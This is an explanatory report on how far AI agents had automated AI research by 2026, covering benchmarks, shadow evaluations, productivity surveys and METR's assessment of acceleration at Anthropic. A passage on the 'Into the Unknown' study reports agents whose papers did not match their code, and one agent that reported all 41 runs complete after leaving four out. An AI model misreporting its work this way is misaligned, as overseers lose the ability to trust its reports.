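Models have also improved at building machine learning systems. MLE-Bench tests this with 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company. An agent is given a small model that has had only pretraining, one of four, and must train it to score as high as possible on one of seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and answering medical questions. In April 2026 the best agents, running Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 25–28%, while the versions trained and released by the small models' own developers averaged 51%.

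The developers' teams presumably had far more time and computing power than the agents, but they had to make one model that was good at many things, while each agent could concentrate on a single test. The agents still scored only about half as much, which suggests that in April they were far from matching a professional team at this stage of training, even with a clear target.

### Automated alignment research

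Alignment researchers have given agents more freedom to choose their own methods. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. In the experiment, a strong model learns from a weak model's judgements, some of which are wrong, and the aim is to have it perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

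$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{method's score}-\text{weak model's score}}{\text{score with correct answers}-\text{weak model's score}}$$

Suppose the weak model got 60% of questions right and the strong model, trained on correct answers, got 80%. A method that brought the strong model to 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents then worked on the same problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments, sharing their findings and trying again. They recovered 97% of the gap after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing.

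The experiment shows that a laboratory can buy a large amount of this work quickly, since computing costs only $22.50 an hour and many agents can work at once. It doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher, because the agents had ten times the roughly 80 hours that two people work in a full-time week.

The winning method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, probably because anyone who tests hundreds of ideas against one score will find some that score well because of peculiarities of the setup. People do this too, but agents can do it much faster. Calculating the score also required the correct answers, which researchers won't have when they need to supervise a model that knows more than they do.

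### What a fixed score leaves out

In all these tests, someone had already decided what counted as an improvement and how to measure it. This makes repeated attempts very productive, because an agent can tell almost at once whether a change has helped. METR found that when progress is easy to check, agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one of its tests, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code.

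Tests usually leave out some of the difficulties of ordinary work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that METR's tasks don't involve working with or competing against anyone else, and that few of them punish mistakes or require an agent to use a scarce resource carefully. A large training run involves all of these. METR has studied 16 such complications. According to emptysqua.re, a programmer's blog, they hinder AI more than people, but AI is improving at about the same rate on tasks made messy by these complications as on tidy ones. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost worthless as a guide to automation. That goes too far if AI is only some way behind on messy work and improving at a similar rate, though METR's messiest tasks are still much tidier than running a laboratory.

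An automatic score can also miss part of what people want. METR asked the maintainers of several software projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half, because the code broke something else, ignored the project's conventions or didn't really fix the bug. A person's first attempt often needs changes too, so the maintainers might have accepted many of these fixes after a round of comments. But an agent that sees only the test results can't learn what the maintainers would object to.

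METR has begun to test models on research tasks that people have to judge because a program can't score them. Models do worse on these than on coding, according to the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

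## AI on open-ended research and choosing what to study

Researchers have to decide which questions are worth their time, what evidence would answer them, and when an approach has failed, usually without a score to guide them. AI agents are worse at these decisions than at writing code and running experiments. They improved in 2026, though, especially at designing experiments for a problem someone else had chosen.

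### Shadow evaluations

Developers can test an agent on a whole project by submitting its papers to a conference, but reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and announce only those accepted.

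In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, so it can't find the answer online, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether developers can separate a language model's personality into traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about models that predict from tables of data, such as clinical or financial records. Its goal was to detect when new data has made such a model less accurate, without raising an alarm over harmless changes.

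Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 of model credit, plus credit for graphics chips. They could also search the web, start helper agents and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The papers' authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

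| | Personality traits | Changes in tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent settled on a direction | After 5 hours, although it had planned 42 hours of exploration | After rejecting six approaches in the first 14 hours |
| Share of the $3,000 spent | Just over a third | About 40% |
| Grade from the paper's authors | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

Both agents started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it for something less interesting when the test failed. A small test can easily miss a real effect, so they may have discarded ideas that would have worked. The second agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called this "a huge leap". The graders also thought both papers were hard to follow and used poorly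 chosen data. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither agent abandoned its overall approach, although each could have had a new helper agent start over without seeing the failed attempts.

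If models can recognise bad research better than they can do good research, a laboratory could use their reviews as a reward in reinforcement learning. Reviews of these two papers can't show whether models have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

### How much two failures can show

Two failures are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed, since agents that could answer half of such questions would still fail on both a quarter of the time. The experiment is more useful for showing how the agents failed. Kirgis and colleagues found similar problems when they gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly.

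The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study, and the team acknowledges that some members' public doubts about runaway self-improvement could have influenced the study's design. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have made them more likely to write up negative results.

No human researcher attempted the questions under the same six-day deadline. The original research took months, so a person might also have failed. But a shortage of time or money doesn't explain why the agents using Opus 4.8 stopped exploring on the first day and left most of their credit unspent.

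### Newer models and more questions

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more projects. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to papers in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and machine learning for science. They also set conditions a good follow-up had to meet, which the agents could read in advance. Nine agents attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit.

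None of the 135 papers met every condition. The agent failed at least one honesty check on 114 of them, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers didn't match the experimental records. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing every honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers and meeting 84% of the other conditions.

Requiring a paper to meet every condition is harsh. If a paper had 20 independent conditions and an agent met each one 84% of the time, it would meet them all only 3% of the time. On a looser standard, GPT-6 Astra met at least 90% of the scientists' conditions for success on four of its 15 papers, while Opus 4.8 did so on none. However, GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own.

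Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of the list it used to launch runs. It then checked its progress against the same list and reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 attempts, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but carried on without trying to fix it. So agents can fail to change course even when a scientist has chosen the research direction and defined success.

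The best evidence in favour of AI comes from a test of a narrower skill. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight fixed problems similar to those at AI companies. Each model designed a series of experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. For comparison, Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem.

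Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this human baseline (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores show no such acceleration. Both findings can be true if extra computing brings diminishing returns. If doubling the computing raised a score by only two points, a model that scored two points more than an expert would count as twice as efficient. Small gains in the score can therefore look like large gains in research taste.

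The models did much better in *TasteVal* than in the shadow evaluations. This could be because Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, or because *TasteVal* provided a fixed problem and a score to aim for. Running Opus 5.5 on the shadow evaluations would help to separate the two explanations.

Some evidence from political science suggests that choosing a question is harder for AI than designing a study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with published work by a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions.

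### Choosing between ideas

Anthropic's next-step test covers smaller decisions. It uses real sessions from January to March 2026 in which Anthropic researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. At each of 129 points where a session took a detour, various models saw only the work so far and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice.

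All the models faced the same moments, so the rise in the best model's share of wins, from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, is informative. The 64% itself flatters the models, because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher made a mistake. Suppose a model would win only 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well. If researchers go wrong in a fraction $q$ of all their decisions, the model's overall share of wins is

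$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

This reaches 50% only when $q$ is about 0.68. On that assumption, the model would have better judgement overall only if researchers went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. The model could still be useful as a second opinion when a project seems stuck.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposed AI safety projects is better. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The researchers' initial preferences matched each other's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, so *TASTE* keeps only comparisons in which a researcher was highly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

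On the remaining 92 pairs of proposals, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model clearly beat chance. Some models changed their judgement when the proposals appeared in a different order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions repeated the researchers' guidance not to focus on this.

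Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). This fits Zvi Mowshowitz's view, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

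These scores are a rough guide, however. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score five points above or below 50%. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and also said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Nobody carried out the projects, so the test measures agreement with the researchers rather than whether the researchers were right.

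In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare models' proposals with what researchers later published, rather than relying on quick opinions. They gave six models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and checked how closely these matched papers from 2026. The models often identified the right broad direction but were much worse at anticipating specific approaches. However, the test gives no credit for a good idea that nobody else has had.

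### When people step in

OpenAI found from its own records that the output of its researchers' agents grew in every phase of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of that output. This share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, since a plan may take one paragraph while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. It also depends on what researchers choose to delegate.

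The record of human interventions is more informative. People intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they usually changed the direction of the work or just supplied a missing detail. It also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably excludes much of the most open-ended work.

Even an occasional need for help matters a lot in long projects. Suppose half of all successful six-hour tasks needed no help, and the need for help arose at a constant rate. Then only about 1% of 40-hour projects would finish without help. The share would be higher if agents got better at correcting themselves during a project.

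### Mathematical discoveries as evidence

AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the best evidence that models can be original. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture by finding arrangements of points in a plane with more pairs exactly one unit apart than the mathematician Paul Erdős had thought possible. The conjecture had appeared in April on a list of Erdős's ten most important problems, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August 2026 review of public data.

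In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than a century, so Claude can't simply have repeated a known solution.

But people had chosen these problems long before. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, by his account, Claude overtook him near the end. An earlier Anthropic result related to the same hypothesis needed less direction. An employee who isn't a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. *How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that such simple prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer.

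Checking results is much easier in mathematics than in most machine learning research. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An agent can try thousands of bad ideas, and the checker will reject any invalid proof.

Small machine learning experiments are less reliable than full-sized training runs for judging which ideas work at scale. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ideas for improving a model, of which ten would help in a full-sized run. If all ten pass a small test, and 5% of the others pass by luck, about 60 ideas will look promising, but only about one in six of them would help. Somebody still has to decide which of the 60 to test in an expensive full-sized run.

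A clear score doesn't guarantee rapid progress. By August 2026, AI had helped solve three problems that year from well-known lists of open questions in mathematics. But progress in public contests to make programs more efficient showed no clear acceleration, even though anyone can measure the results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, five contributions credited to AI accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which was not unusually large by past standards. Laboratories may be keeping their best discoveries secret, or people may have spent less on AI for these contests than for mathematics.

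The mathematical results are strong evidence that models can have new ideas, but much weaker evidence that they can run a machine learning laboratory. The agents in the shadow evaluations also had reasonable ideas, but they failed because they tested those ideas badly and misjudged when to give up.

People can avoid some of these failures by turning more of their research into problems with a score. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that AI could take over such problems in safety research while people decide which scores are worth improving. A laboratory could do the same to make its models more capable. It could then automate much of the search for better methods before AI was good at choosing what to study, as long as gains in small experiments usually carried over to large ones.

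## How much AI has sped up programmers, researchers and laboratories

AI that can build and run experiments should let people do research faster, even if they still choose what to study. The speed-up is hard to measure. A programmer may finish a task in a tenth of the time without her team getting better results, and a team may run twice as many experiments without its models improving twice as fast. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026 range from 1.3 to 12 times, mostly because they measure different things.

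### Programmers in METR's experiments

The most careful evidence about individual programmers dates from early 2025, when the tools were much weaker. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR had 16 programmers list 246 tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in large open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

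Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had reduced the time they needed by 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it but felt like 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. They spent less time writing code, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The trial was also a hard test for AI, because the programmers already knew their projects very well.

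METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) reported these results in February and considered them unreliable. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. People who run several agents at once also find it hard to say how long any one task took.

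Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of a speed-up. Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to 20 minutes and not speed up the others. Over all ten, she would work 1.5 times as fast. If she held back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would measure a speed-up of only about 1.1 times.

METR then ran a survey in May 2026 that was larger and more detailed than earlier ones by AI companies. METR (2026) asked people three differently worded questions about how much more value they produced because they had AI, and also asked how they divided their working time. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, while the median estimate of the gain in speed was threefold.

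Both answers can be right. A programmer might build a chart of test results in one hour instead of ten, but if she would never have spent ten hours on it, the chart is probably worth much less than ten hours of her time. AI makes many optional tasks faster, so people do more of them, which raises their speed more than the value of their work. The answers may also be too high. If the respondents overestimated their speed as much as the programmers in the first trial did, a reported threefold gain would really be twofold. Nobody has checked whether people still make errors of that size with current tools.

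### What Anthropic's staff report

Staff at Anthropic who used Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The essay considers that very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

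Only 16 people answered an earlier survey about Claude Opus 4.6, and their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%. The average gain was 152%, or about 2.5 times as productive. Removing one answer of 700% lowers that to about 2.2 times.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in its February risk report. METR thought the results were of little use as evidence because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and Anthropic's framing of the questions. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

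### Code, experiments and agent hours

Companies can count code and experiments without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's figure of 80% for the share of its code written by Claude shows how widely its engineers use Claude, but not how much faster they work. Claude could write 80% of the code without increasing the total if it only wrote what people would otherwise have written themselves.

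Anthropic also says that each engineer now produces eight times as much code, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines without regard to quality. The baseline is unclear too. The company's essay compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024, but Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic comparing it with 2021–2025, a period that includes some of the rise. The magazine adds that the figures were unaudited and came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

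OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long its agents run, not how much useful work they do. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure adds up the hours of agents working at the same time, including helpers that other agents started. It comes to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours a person works.

The total running time of OpenAI's agents has kept growing. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, 11 times as long as in May. That is almost two agents per researcher running day and night. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 of computation a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used $23,000 or more. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team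 Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for a typical research employee had already risen 124-fold between December and early September, though research productivity almost certainly rose far less.

OpenAI's records show some signs that agents are doing useful work. Researchers ask for less help on an internal troubleshooting channel, and one team has stopped running its support sessions. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had also given researchers more compute, so agents may be only part of the reason.

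A more informative figure comes from a survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation. OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would achieve as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about

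$$\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 1.67$$

times as productive. This is far below what Anthropic's staff report, perhaps because the question made people think about what they would lose. The true gain could be smaller if teams would give up their least productive members first. It could be larger if respondents assumed that they would still have older agents to fall back on. Like other surveys, this one asked about a choice that nobody actually had to make.

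OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its newest models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited people with all the ideas.

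### From faster coding to faster research

Because of Amdahl's law, even an accurate measurement of how much faster people write code would overstate how much faster they do research. If coding takes up a fraction $f$ of a project and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 64% as long as before, so it is 1.56 times as fast. If coding took no time, the project would still be only 1.67 times as fast. To make the whole project four times as fast, AI would have to eliminate three-quarters of all the work, which includes reading, planning and waiting for results as well as coding.

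This calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same projects in the same way. The gain could be larger if easier coding lets them test ideas they would previously have had to skip. But experiments also need compute, so a laboratory whose staff worked 1.56 times as fast would usually improve its models by a smaller factor.

Both adjustments are hard to estimate from code or agent hours. An alternative is to measure how fast the laboratory's models improve and then work out how much of any change is due to AI.

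### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. It worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic's invitation. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it access to their models.

METR got most of the data it asked for from Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, and training compute figures. It also saw staff numbers, who had contributed to which improvements, spending on running agents, and internal documents about Claude's autonomous research. METR held about 15 interviews with important staff, though Anthropic ruled out some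 particularly sensitive topics, and it met frequently with two researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

In return, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

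Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing.

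METR's main conclusion is that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Most METR staff on the project share this view, but they still disagree among themselves.

### How the index measures progress

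The main published evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale created by Epoch AI to combine many tests into a single score. No one test can cover several years of progress, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. The index therefore estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, using a method from educational testing. In its standard form, the expected score of model $m$ on test $b$ is

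$$p_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $a_b$ sets how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still appear on one scale if other models link their tests.

hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, the analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a turning point. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. METR put the turning point in October 2025 and got a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years of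 its earlier progress in one.

The choice of turning point can greatly change the result when few models come after it. In April 2026, with Mythos Preview as its newest model, Anthropic got a ratio of 1.86 if the second line began at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 if it began at Opus 4.6. METR had more data because it could include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These models also explain why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, different sets of tests and some models left out, and that nearly every version showed progress at around twice the earlier rate.

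Even with these checks, a gain of ten points has no fixed meaning outside the tests, and ten points at the top of the scale may take more or less research than ten at the bottom. The tests also consist mostly of tasks that are easy to grade, which METR thinks could make the acceleration look larger than it is on messier work. But METR also found that the index had sometimes understated real-world changes. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not risen much faster than before even though AI has begun to solve problems that had been open for decades.

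The doubling also matters because Anthropic had promised to have strong protections against theft and close monitoring of its own AI development in place by the time AI was fitting two years of progress into one. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold, but according to Rodriguez, METR got a figure of 1.97 from the company's private data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Anthropic has since said in its filing for the share sale that it has crossed the threshold.

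### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR doubts they could have kept it going for so long.

The public version omits most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and what remains is fairly weak. Researchers told METR that Claude had sped up their work considerably, and one said the company had found promising directions only because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. However, METR believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence of AI's contribution. METR's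 case depends more on that contribution having grown since then, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence for this growth.

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, staff using the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little thought into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

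Claude mostly worked as an assistant. According to Anthropic figures cited by Rodriguez, the share of research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, although it saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. That conclusion fits what OpenAI's researchers say about where their main ideas come from. If METR is right about the pace, a laboratory can speed up a great deal while people still make most of the important decisions.

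Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project combine the doubling with the 80% to estimate how much faster AI makes progress than it would otherwise be. The answer is less than two, because some of the acceleration would have happened anyway. If the earlier pace was 1 and the current pace is 2, then AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI multiplies it by

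$$\frac{2}{1.2}\approx 1.7$$

Another way to divide the credit is to treat the doubling as a product of two factors and assign AI 80% of it on a logarithmic scale. AI's factor is then $2^{0.8}$, which also rounds to 1.7.

The figure of 1.7 is much less precise than it looks. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace would give between 1.2 and 2.1. If the pace had truly doubled but AI were responsible for only half of the increase, the figure would be 1.3. The project's forecasts, which use 1.7, are therefore very sensitive to a guess whose basis few people outside METR and Anthropic can examine.

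Lifland and colleagues point out that making progress 1.7 times as fast is a much larger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If progress rose with the square root of the work researchers do, for example, they would have to become 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. On the same assumption, the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, above the top of METR's range. A fourfold gain would make it twice as fast, so the claim that looked very unlikely in spring may have been closer to the truth by autumn.

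### Other explanations for the faster pace

An increase of this size has happened before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, speeding up in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully, using four measures of capability. It fitted several kinds of curve to part of the data, including a straight line and one that bends upwards, and checked which best predicted the rest. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

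Epoch AI attributes this acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps before answering. AI could do very little research in 2024, so a new training method alone was apparently enough to nearly double the pace. A new training method could have had a similar effect at Anthropic in 2025. But METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the doubling it found comes on top of most of the gain from reasoning models.

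The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a simpler cause, which is that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allows for a one-off jump, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15 points a year, so a rate 1.9 times as high adds roughly 14 extra points over a year. A one-off gain of seven or eight points, which is plausible, would account for more than half of them. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. If he is right, outsiders can't judge the main reason.

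Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its models used to trail its competitors' best models, and copying an approach that someone else has shown to work is easier than finding a new one. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when METR compares its models with competitors' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow, but suggests that competitors might have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

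OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. On its own version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers use agents very heavily, yet if the two scales are comparable, its figure is only 1.2 times Epoch AI's. The two periods overlap, which makes any acceleration look smaller, and the versions may include different tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and agents, while mathematics accounts for more of the progress at the top of Epoch AI's. Still, OpenAI's figures are a reason not to assume that every leading laboratory has doubled its pace.

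Faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that Naam cites. METR ruled out training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. This explanation may partly overlap with AI's contribution, because the money Anthropic spends on running Claude as a researcher is also an input to research.

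On the public evidence, it seems likely that Anthropic's models have been improving faster since late 2025, partly because of AI. The doubling is less certain, and the 80% figure is less certain still. METR's conclusion is more credible because its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration and so had no forecast of one to defend.

### What companies could disclose

Outsiders could better judge how much AI has sped up this work if companies published a few more figures. OpenAI says laboratories should have to report signs of recursive self-improvement, and it has published its monthly success rates on tasks of different lengths. Naam thinks Anthropic should publish such figures too. METR has asked the US government to measure how far the leading developers have automated their research, and Anthropic has promised a report with its own analysis.

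The most useful disclosures would distinguish between the competing explanations.

| What a company would publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Scores for all its models, released or not, with the date each finished training | Whether progress really sped up, and when |
| Compute for each training run | Whether larger runs caused one-off jumps |
| Yearly growth in staff, experimental compute and spending on agents | How much of the acceleration came from larger inputs |
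| Compute needed to reach a fixed score with current methods | Whether the methods themselves are improving faster |
| How researchers divide their time | How much work people still have to do |
| Main improvements in each model, with who proposed and tested them | Whether AI contributes ideas as well as code |

Most of these figures would reveal little about how a company trains its models, especially if it gave growth rates instead of totals. An outside auditor might have to examine the list of improvements in private and publish only the share due to AI, because the list would reveal a lot. Companies could also make their staff surveys more useful by using larger samples, better framing and more finely graded answers, as METR's *Updated Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends.

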